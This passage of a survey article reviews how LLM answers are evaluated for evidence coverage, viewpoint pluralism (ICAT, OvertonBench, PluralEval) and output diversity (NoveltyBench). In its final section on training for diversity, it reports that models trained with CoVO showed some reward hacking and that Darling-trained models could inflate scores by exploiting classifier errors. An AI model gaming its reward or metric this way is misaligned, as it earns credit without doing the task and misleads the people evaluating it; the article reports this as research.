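Search is still the limiting factor when it misses evidence the answer needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested questions about a single long text. At a context length of 100K, a search had to return 10 pieces of text to include all the evidence for a question that depended on one fact, but 92 for a question that combined two. A system that returns only ten pieces will miss evidence for many two-fact questions. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every method found about 80% or more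 of the nuggets, and the model could write a passable answer with a fraction of them.

### Why the evidence is lost

When Tu and colleagues asked for 18 sentences from the start instead of 12, the share of nuggets that reached the answer didn't change. This suggests that nuggets weren't lost because 12 sentences are too few for 12 nuggets and the text connecting them. Cutting each document to 250 words probably did little harm either, because documents in this collection average 167 words.

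A second experiment shows that the model had overlooked usable evidence. Tu and colleagues asked it to criticise its first answer, name the documents it had underused and write a new answer of about 18 sentences from the same ten documents. After two such rounds, the share of vital nuggets with full support rose from 0.338 to 0.424, and the share of retrieved nuggets that reached the answer rose from 0.326 to 0.391. A third round brought no further improvement. The gain in fully supported vital nuggets is about as large as the largest difference in retrieved coverage between the methods.

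Tu and colleagues also suggest why extra coverage may not help, though they note that their experiments do not isolate the cause. Documents chosen to cover many different nuggets have fewer facts in common, so a short answer has to jump between unrelated points instead of developing a few of them. This explanation is consistent with earlier findings that language models use long, dense contexts unevenly.

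Errors in the links are another possible explanation. The oracle picks the documents that Llama linked to the most new nuggets, so it tends to pick documents with false links. The scoring uses the same links, so the oracle's 0.888 is partly due to Llama's mistakes, and the model can't take a fact from a document that doesn't contain it. The same errors could also exaggerate the gap in alpha-nDCG between 0.718 and 0.887.

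Two other results fit this explanation, though neither proves it. When Tu and colleagues told the model which documents supposedly contained the nuggets it had missed, only 38% of the retrieved nuggets reached the answer. When they gave it the text of the missing nuggets, that figure rose to 77%, but the share of sentences supported by their citations fell from 70.3% to 41.3%. If the oracle had linked the nuggets to the right documents, the model should often have been able to find a supporting document to cite. However, Qwen2.5-7B may be poor at this, and a stronger model might use much more of the evidence. People could check the oracle's links for a few dozen topics to see how many of the missing nuggets were in the documents.

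## Coverage of viewpoints

Some questions have no agreed answer that an assessor could divide into nuggets. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the government should tighten gun laws may want to know what people on each side think. For such questions, an evaluator can use viewpoints as the subtopics and count how many the answer includes.

### Overton pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable views on it.

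Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar responses, and removing groups that have too little support or that people consider unreasonable. An evaluator can then calculate two scores for an answer. Viewpoint recall is subtopic recall with the window's viewpoints as the subtopics, and viewpoint precision is the share of the answer's viewpoints that are reasonable. Precision matters because the definition excludes unreasonable views, and an answer could reach full recall by including every opinion.

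In an early test, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The test counts two viewpoints per question, so an answer labelled "both" has full coverage. Few contested questions have only two sides, so later benchmarks use longer lists of viewpoints.

### Accuracy and coverage in ICAT

An answer could also cover many viewpoints by making things up. ICAT, which Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, gives credit only for claims that a search can support. It has three steps:

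1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own.
2. A search looks for passages about each claim, and a smaller model decides whether at least one of them supports it.
3. ICAT matches the supported claims to a list of aspects, its name for subtopics.

The two resulting scores are

S_fact = supported claims ÷ all claims

S_coverage = aspects with at least one supported claim ÷ all aspects

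and ICAT combines them as

ICAT_β = (1 + β²) · S_fact · S_coverage ÷ (β² · S_fact + S_coverage)

At the default β of 1, accuracy and coverage have equal weight. A higher β gives more weight to coverage.

Suppose the question is how coffee affects health, and the aspects are alertness, protection against disease, anxiety and sleep. An answer makes three supported claims about alertness, one supported claim about disease and one unsupported claim about sleep. S_fact is 4/5 and S_coverage is 2/4, so the combined score is 0.62. With β at 2, it falls to 0.54. Adding five more supported claims about alertness would raise S_fact to 9/10 and the combined score from 0.62 to 0.64, although the answer would still have no supported claims about anxiety or sleep. An answer can therefore raise its ICAT score slightly by adding supported claims about an aspect it already covers.

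Samarinas and colleagues tested three versions with subtopics from TREC's Web Track. For 50 queries, three Mechanical Turk workers per answer marked which subtopics the answer covered. The workers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.829. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each version's coverage scores and the workers'.

| Version | Source of aspects | Matching of claims to aspects | Search in ClueWeb09 | Web search |
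|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | TREC | TREC's judgements of the supporting page | 0.196 | – |
| ICAT-S | TREC | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.422 | 0.525 |
| ICAT-A | A language model | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.246 | 0.055 |

Even the best correlation explains only 28% of the variation, though Samarinas and colleagues call the agreement strong. ICAT-M does poorly despite using human judgements, probably because it assumes that a claim covers every subtopic of the page that supports it.

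ICAT-S and ICAT-A use the same model for matching, so the large gap between them comes from their lists of aspects. Samarinas and colleagues observed that the generated aspects were more thorough than TREC's, and they expect ICAT-A to do better against a fuller human list. They may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because the workers looked only for TREC's subtopics. Samarinas and colleagues also warn that scores may be too high if similar models write the aspects and the answers.

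The accuracy check also depends on the search. With web search, 75% of GPT-4's claims had support, compared with 34% when the search was limited to ClueWeb09. A claim passes if a single passage supports it, which is a particular problem for opinions. Samarinas and colleagues want an answer about legislation to include every political party's views, but the claim that a tax is unfair would pass if any page argued the same. Their experiment doesn't test such cases, because TREC's subtopics are mostly search needs rather than positions in a dispute.

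### Viewpoints from people's votes

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, carried out the kind of survey that Sorensen and colleagues had proposed. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, they

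- wrote a short statement of their own view,
- rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective, and
- voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). Coverage is the fraction of groups covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size, much as NTCIR's metrics use intent probabilities.

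For example, the gun control question produced six groups. An answer that represents only the people who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and those with a mixed position (5%) has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models got 0.

The table shows scores adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the last column.

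| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Political questions, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.329 |
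| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.292 |

The average unweighted score is 0.39. A hypothetical system that covered every viewpoint covered by any of the eight models would score only 0.69. The models' ranking is much less certain than their low overall scores. In the unweighted results across all questions, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, where it scored 0.492. In an earlier pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and only political questions, o4-mini ranked first.

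The cut-off of 4 also affects the order of the models. With cut-offs from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the median Kendall's tau with the original unweighted ranking was 0.64, meaning that about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places.

### How well the LLM judge matched people

Gemini predicted each participant's rating of an answer from the person's written statement and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly lower than the 0.70-point error from averaging those seven ratings.

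Poole-Dayan and colleagues report much stronger agreement for whole models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automatic scores. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven models in each comparison kept their human ratings. The last two columns of the table have a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

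The judge can score a new model, but only on questions for which people have already rated some answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the judge on three models released later in 2025. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, lower than any of the original eight. Given the judge's error on Claude, these scores need checking against human ratings.

### Viewpoints from online discussions

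*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) collects viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts, which avoids the cost of a survey. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar opinions and summarises each group. An LLM judge then decides which summaries an answer matches. Coverage fell when the user's message revealed a belief, because the models left out opposing views.

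The paper's peer reviewers questioned the matching, so Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions, half of them matches. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of its errors were too lenient, matching opinions that shared a topic but differed in substance. Mundada and colleagues reply that comparisons between models remain valid because the judge is lenient towards all of them. That holds only if every model benefits equally, and a model that writes vague answers would probably benefit more than one that states each position precisely.

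One reviewer also objected that some results count viewpoints across several answers to the same prompt, although a user normally sees only one.

### Who decides which views count?

OvertonBench's list of views comes from people in the United States, although many of its questions came from people around the world. A view that is common in India but rare in America may not appear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply to a particular population and time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met its criteria, and none tested coverage separately by country or social group.

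A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. As they note, PluralEval can also work with other sources of opinion, but that doesn't correct the bias in the scores they report.

Using a language model to write the list introduces different errors. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from a debate website and Reddit, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. Splitting one view into several changes the scores, just as splitting a subtopic does. Human lists can have this problem too. In OvertonBench, participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group but 49% of those from other groups, so many of the groups overlap.

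Scores also rise when the list of viewpoints is short and general. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted OvertonScore to medical dilemmas, using four values from medical ethics in place of people's opinions, and found an average coverage of 0.86. An answer did well if it discussed values on both sides of the decision, as judged by a language model rather than by people who held those values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) uses an even easier rule: an answer passes if it includes two mainstream viewpoints. An answer with two of the six views on gun control would pass, but it scores 0.33 on OvertonBench.

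*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* estimates the space of human responses from a sample rather than from a list of opinions. But researchers still have to decide whom to sample and which responses are legitimate.

### Should rare views count as much as common ones?

Without weights, every group in OvertonBench counts equally, whatever its size. Three of the political questions show how much this matters.

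| Question | Groups | Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | 4 | o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Climate policy | 4 | Gemma 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Death penalty | 9 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Death penalty | 9 | GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

An answer on climate policy that represents 80% of participants gets the same score as one that represents 5%. Weighting reverses the ranking of the two models on the death penalty.

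The figures for conversion therapy are consistent with a total of 61 participants. Claude's answer covered two groups with 50 people in total, so if everyone belonged to a group, the other 11 groups had one member each. o4-mini's answer covered five groups with 53 people in total. Its unweighted coverage was two and a half times Claude's, but it represented only three more people.

OvertonBench includes groups of one, but one person in 61 is hardly a significant share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues proposed a minimum level of support for this reason. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights may be impractical when there are many rare views, and offer the weighted score as a remedy.

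A reviewer criticised PluralEval on similar grounds, arguing that the Overton window depends on how common a view is. Mundada and colleagues reply that Sorensen and colleagues' definition does not weight views. Both are partly right, because in that definition popularity helps determine whether a view belongs in the window, but every view inside it counts equally.

Weighting every view by its popularity has a drawback too, because including minority views adds little to the score. An answer that gives only the majority's opinion on climate policy already scores 0.80. Excluding very small groups and weighting the rest equally would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the minimum group size.

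### Naming a view and representing it

An LLM judge that looks for matching opinions may count a view as covered even if the answer mentions it only to dismiss it, or describes it in terms its supporters would reject. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a study of generated book reviews, Gemini 2.5 writing as different personas covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. All the models covered far fewer of the perspectives that people took on those topics.

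OvertonBench asks people who hold a view whether an answer represents it. This is its main advantage over automatic matching, but one-sided answers may score higher than balanced ones. For example, if two groups disagree, a balanced answer with an average rating of 3.5 from each group has a coverage of 0, while a one-sided answer rated 5 by one group and 1 by the other has a coverage of 0.5.

The results for o4-mini suggest that this happens. On climate policy, its answer represented only the majority who favoured regulation. It had the highest OvertonScore on the political questions, yet people in a separate study rated it the second most politically slanted model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41, where negative slant favours Democrats). They suggest that an answer with several perspectives may look biased next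 to a bland one. However, one-sided answers that please a large group would produce the same pattern. With only seven models, the correlation could also easily be due to chance.

A fair answer may also need to tell readers that some views have better support than others. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window could encourage this, and suggest that answers state how much support each view has. OvertonScore gives no credit for stating this, even in its weighted form. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing questions about values instead of facts. However, their list includes "Are there aliens?" and whether social media harms young people, which depend at least partly on evidence.

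Asking participants separately whether an answer describes their view accurately and whether it favours that view would help distinguish fair representation from agreement.

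## NoveltyBench and repeated samples from one model

The scores for facts and viewpoints mostly describe one answer at a time, so they can't show whether a model gives everyone the same answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety across answers by sampling ten answers to one prompt, grouping those that are equivalent for a user, and counting the groups. A second score combines the groups with quality ratings, using a formula adapted from search evaluation.

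### Prompts with many good answers

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them in four categories:

- randomness, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die
- facts with many correct answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa
- creative writing, such as telling a riddle
- subjective questions, such as the best car to get in 2023

The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow several good answers. In a check of 100 prompts, half of which GPT-4o had accepted, its decisions matched human labels 85% of the time. Some of the accepted prompts are doubtful. One asks for an introduction to the "audit" as a research method in social science, and a student who asks this needs one correct explanation more than ten different ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned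 Model Collaboration* (2025) objects that *NoveltyBench*'s prompts are simple and often lead to short answers with little room for variation.

Each of the ten answers comes from a new conversation, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks each word, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. Most providers' default settings give less variety, so the scores are a best case.

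### Counting different answers

Two answers are functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would probably not benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. A classifier, which is a small language model trained to label pairs of answers, decides which answers belong together. Each group is an equivalence class, and the first score is

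distinct_k = number of equivalence classes among k answers

distinct_k is like the numerator of subtopic recall, with classes as the subtopics. It has no denominator because nobody lists the possible answers in advance. The classes come from the samples themselves, so distinct_k cannot show which good answers a model never gives.

The expected score follows from the probability of each class. Suppose a model gives an answer in a certain class with probability q. All k independent samples miss that class with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities over all classes gives the expected number of classes that appear:

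E[distinct_k] = Σ (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

If three classes have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is almost certain to appear in ten samples. Each of the others appears with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so the expected score is 2.30.

| Probabilities of the classes | Expected distinct_k for k = 10 |
|---|---|
| One class with probability 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.8, and twenty classes with 0.01 each | 2.91 |
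| Three classes with 1/3 each | 2.95 |
| Twenty classes with 0.05 each | 8.03 |

The third and fourth rows describe very different models. One gives the same answer 80% of the time and one of twenty rare answers otherwise, while the other gives three answers equally often. Their expected scores are almost the same with ten samples, but with 100 samples the first would score about 13.7 and the second 3.

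The last row describes a fair 20-sided die. A model that simulated the die perfectly would score 8.03, while one that never repeated a number would score 10, so a higher score doesn't always mean better randomness.

### Patience and utility

The second score borrows its user model from rank-biased precision, which Moffat and Zobel introduced for search results in 2008. Their reader always looks at the first result, then continues to each next one with a fixed probability p. The reader reaches rank i with probability pⁱ⁻¹. If gᵢ is the gain from the result at rank i, the score is

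RBP = (1 − p) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · gᵢ

Zhang and colleagues replace the next result with another answer from the model. They call p the user's patience and set it to 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if no earlier answer is in the same class and 0 otherwise. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 10. For ten answers, the weights fall from 0.224 for the first to 0.030 for the last.

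| Ten answers, all with a quality of 10 | utility_k |
|---|---|
| All equivalent | 2.24 |
| One different answer, in second place | 4.03 |
| One different answer, in tenth place | 2.54 |
| All different | 10.00 |

The model draws its answers independently, so the position of the different answer is random. The score averages 3.20 over all ten positions. Most of this random variation cancels out over 1,100 prompts, but it adds noise to small tests. An evaluator could remove it by averaging the utility over many orderings of the same ten answers.

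A repeated answer adds nothing to the score, as in alpha-nDCG with α set to 1. If a model tells a joke badly and then tells the same joke well, only the bad version counts. Later answers are discounted more steeply than in alpha-nDCG, with the tenth answer having 13% of the weight of the first, compared with 29%.

Unlike alpha-nDCG, utility_k is not normalised by an ideal ranking, so it does not adjust for how many good answers a prompt allows. A request to toss a coin has only two good answers, so its utility can't exceed 4.03. Even a fair coin would average 3.73, because it sometimes repeats the first result before the other side appears. A low utility may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the model, although this does not favour any model when all are given the same prompts.

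The choice of p also affects the score. Ten equivalent answers of top quality score 5.00 when p is 0.5 and 1.54 when it is 0.9. In search research, *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) uses 0.8, while *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) uses 0.9 and calls it typical. Zhang and colleagues don't base their 0.8 on data about chatbot users. A fixed p also means that someone who received an excellent answer is as likely to ask for another as someone who received a useless one. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that expected reciprocal rank, the basis of ERR-IA, relaxes this assumption by letting satisfied readers stop.

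The user model also does not match the samples. The formula describes one person who keeps asking for another answer, which people usually do within a conversation, where the model's input includes its earlier answers. Ten separate conversations are closer to ten people who each ask once. The order of the answers has no meaning for them, so distinct_k is the more natural measure.

### Scores of the first 20 models

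Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows 12 of them.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
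| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in its family, gave the most varied answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o. The two scores together give bounds on the average quality of each model's new answers. With independent samples, an early answer is more likely to be new than a late one, so on average the new answers' share of the weight is at least as large as their share of all answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, this share is at least 67.4%, so with a utility of 2.81, its new answers had an average quality of at most 2.81 ÷ 0.674 = 4.2. GPT-4o's 2.88 new answers can carry at most 53% of the weight, so their average quality was above 6.

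Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family are often less diverse than smaller ones. The three Gemma 2 models fit this pattern, but Llama 3.1 405B was more varied than Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o was more varied than GPT-4o mini, which scored 2.65. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) later found only a weak negative correlation (−0.32) between utility on *NoveltyBench* and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

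### Eight people and a second request

*NoveltyBench* includes a human comparison in which its eight authors each answered the 100 prompts they had written for it. Between them, they named seven different winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, and recommended eight different cars. In five sample answers to each question, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times.

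Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in their own answers as roughly a lower bound for people in general, because all eight work or study at the same institution. That is reasonable for questions of taste. However, people building a diversity test may also avoid obvious answers, which would make their answers more varied than those of ordinary users.

NoveltyBench also tested three ways to get more variety from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, with eight answers per prompt. Rewording the prompt each time helped only slightly, as did a standing instruction to give each user a novel answer. Asking for a different answer within the same conversation worked much better. With that method, all three models' answers were about as varied as those from eight people, and the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher on utility than the people's.

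These models could therefore produce other answers, but rarely did so in a new conversation. Someone who wants several names for a horse can ask again in the same conversation. But if thousands of people each ask GPT-4o once to name a grey filly, many will get Silver Mist, its most common suggestion. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out whether users want more variety.

### Models from 2026

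Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, report *NoveltyBench* scores for four newer models:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 3.71 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.23 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Mercury 2 | 2.47 | 2.89 |

All four scores fall within the range of the 2025 results, so there is no sign that newer models are generally more varied. But none of the four is a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some leading models can't be tested under the original settings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, so a researcher would have to use Anthropic's default.

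*UnpredictaBench* tests whether a model can imitate a known random process. Its 448 problems include drawing a number from a stated distribution and shuffling a list. A model passes a problem if a statistical test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. Nemotron 3 Super passed 32.6% of the problems, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. This test can detect faults that distinct_k misses. For example, the five GPT-4o die rolls that Zhang and colleagues print are 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. They include four different numbers, but all five fall between 13 and 17, which would be unlikely with a fair die.

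Across seven models, Abaskohi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between distinct_k and the share of problems passed, and 0.65 between utility and that share. They take this as evidence that raw diversity is not enough. The conclusion may be right, but the negative correlation depends entirely on Llama 3.2 1B, which has a very high distinct_k and a low pass rate. Without that model, the correlation for distinct_k is about 0.58. The correlation for utility is also uncertain with only seven models.

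A model can give varied items within one answer and still repeat itself across answers. Schapiro and colleagues gave models a psychological test that asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar". None of the tests of this kind they tried significantly predicted how much a model's answers varied across repeated samples.

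### How reliable are the groups?

All the distinct_k scores depend on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and used 1,000 of them to train DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model designed for classifying text. The classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text of *NoveltyBench*, but 71% according to the appendix.

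The higher figure is almost certainly correct. Both parts of the paper report an F1 score of 0.811. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2T ÷ (2T + errors), where T is the number of pairs the classifier correctly labels as positive. With 21 errors, a T of 45 gives 90/111, or 0.811, but with 29 errors, no whole number for T gives 0.811.

With 100 test pairs, the 95% interval around the 79% figure is about 70% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often two people agree on the labels, so it is hard to say how much better a classifier could do.

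Errors on pairs can change the count considerably. If the classifier mislabelled every kind of pair 21% of the time, independently of its other decisions, ten equivalent answers would get an average score of about 2.1 instead of 1, and ten different answers would get about 5.4 instead of 10. The published scores range more widely, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real classifier must do better on easy pairs, such as near-copies, and make most of its mistakes on harder ones. Its scores are probably more trustworthy for horse names than for stories.

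The grouping procedure is partly random, and the same answers can produce different numbers of classes. It compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing class and puts it in the first class that matches. Suppose the classifier labels answer B equivalent to both A and C, but labels A and C different. If the answers arrive in the order A, C, B, there are two classes. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then A and B form a class, and C joins it only if B is chosen for the comparison.

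This problem comes partly from the definition, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on which one the user sees first. Suppose one answer recommends a Toyota and another recommends the same Toyota and a Honda. A user who has seen the shorter answer may benefit from the longer one, but a user who has seen the longer answer gains nothing from the shorter one.

Another limitation is that the original classifier can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. It would miss a difference between two long stories that appears only near the end.

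### The quality ratings

Utility also depends on a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Zhang and colleagues use Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Its raw scores have no natural scale, so the researchers convert them to whole numbers from 1 to 10. They set the conversion by matching the distribution of the model's scores on 2,400 answers to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test questions, with the distribution of quality scores from GPT-4.

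As its name shows, the reward model is a version of Gemma 2, and the three Gemma 2 models have the highest utilities of the 20 models. Gemma 2 27B had a utility of 3.77 with 3.03 distinct answers, while Llama 3.1 405B had a utility of 3.39 with 3.20 distinct answers. The Gemma models may have given better answers, but the reward model may also favour text from its own family. Ratings from an unrelated model would help distinguish these explanations. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ratings from GPT-4o mini instead, but it tests different models.

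The comparison with people may have a similar bias. Many of the human answers are a single word or number, while GPT-4o writes a full sentence with a reason. If the reward model scores full sentences higher, part of GPT-4o's higher utility comes from its style rather than the variety of its ideas.

### Training models to vary their answers

Several groups have trained models to give more varied answers and used *NoveltyBench* to measure the result. Their scores are hard to compare across papers because the set-ups differ, so comparisons within one paper are safer. Some use only the 100 curated prompts, and *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which tests a prompting method, takes eight samples instead of ten. If a model's answers fall into three classes with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, taking eight samples lowers the expected distinct_k from 2.30 to 2.14. Even the same model, Llama 3.3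 70B without extra training, scored 2.49 in Zhang and colleagues' test and 2.95 in Li and colleagues'.

Li and colleagues start from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward measures only quality, the model tends to settle on a few successful answers. Their method, Darling, multiplies the quality of each answer by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If one of four answers is equivalent to only one of the other three, its quality is multiplied by two thirds.

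Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, use a different reward, CoVO, which needs no classifier or human ratings. The reward is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability given the prompt, but assigns the prompt a high probability given the answer. They trained on *NoveltyBench*'s 1,000 WildChat prompts and tested on the 100 curated ones. An optional KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

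| Training | Starting model | Distinct before | Distinct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, quality and different four-word sequences | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 3.59 |
| Darling | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 5.49 |
| GRPO, quality only | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.31 |
| Darling | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 4.26 |
| CoVO | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.31 | 8.71 |
| CoVO with KL penalty | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.31 | 7.13 |
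| CoVO | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.62 | 4.52 |

On the 8B model, training for quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while Darling kept it at about the original level. On the 70B model, Darling raised variety above the original level. Part of the effect on the 8B model depends on removing a step from GRPO, which normally divides rewards by their standard deviation. With that step left in, training with the same diversity reward reached only 3.35.

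Darling's scores are not independent of the benchmark, because the classifier that rewards the model during training learned from the same judgements as the one that scores it afterwards. Li and colleagues trained the reward classifier, which can read longer texts, on the same 1,000 labelled pairs that Zhang and colleagues had used, and it was correct on 78% of the held-out pairs. The two classifiers probably share some mistakes, so a model can raise its score by exploiting them as well as by varying its ideas.

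One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how this might happen. A user asks for a single online shop for a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. Three shops are more useful than one to someone who wants ideas, but Li and colleagues also consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. If the classifier also labels such answers distinct, a model can increase its score by repeating a suggestion with new reasons.

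CoVO avoids the shared labels, but its largest gain in diversity came with worse answers. Llama 3.2 3B's distinct_k doubled while its utility barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.89. By the same reasoning as for Llama 3.2 1B, the average quality of its new answers fell from at least 5.6 to at most 4.5. The version with the KL penalty looks better, since its utility rose to 4.88 and its distinct_k was still 7.13. When CoVO was the only training objective, Franceschelli and Musolesi also saw some reward hacking, where a model exploits the reward without doing the task well.

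Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on creativity-test responses that people had written and human raters had scored. They measured diversity by comparing numerical representations of the texts, not with *NoveltyBench*'s classifier. They report that their models had the highest novelty on the *NoveltyBench* leaderboard, but show this only in a chart. In 2026, *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* still described their method as the best on the benchmark, and reported that its own method, which needs no training, raised GPT-4o mini's distinct_k by 28%.

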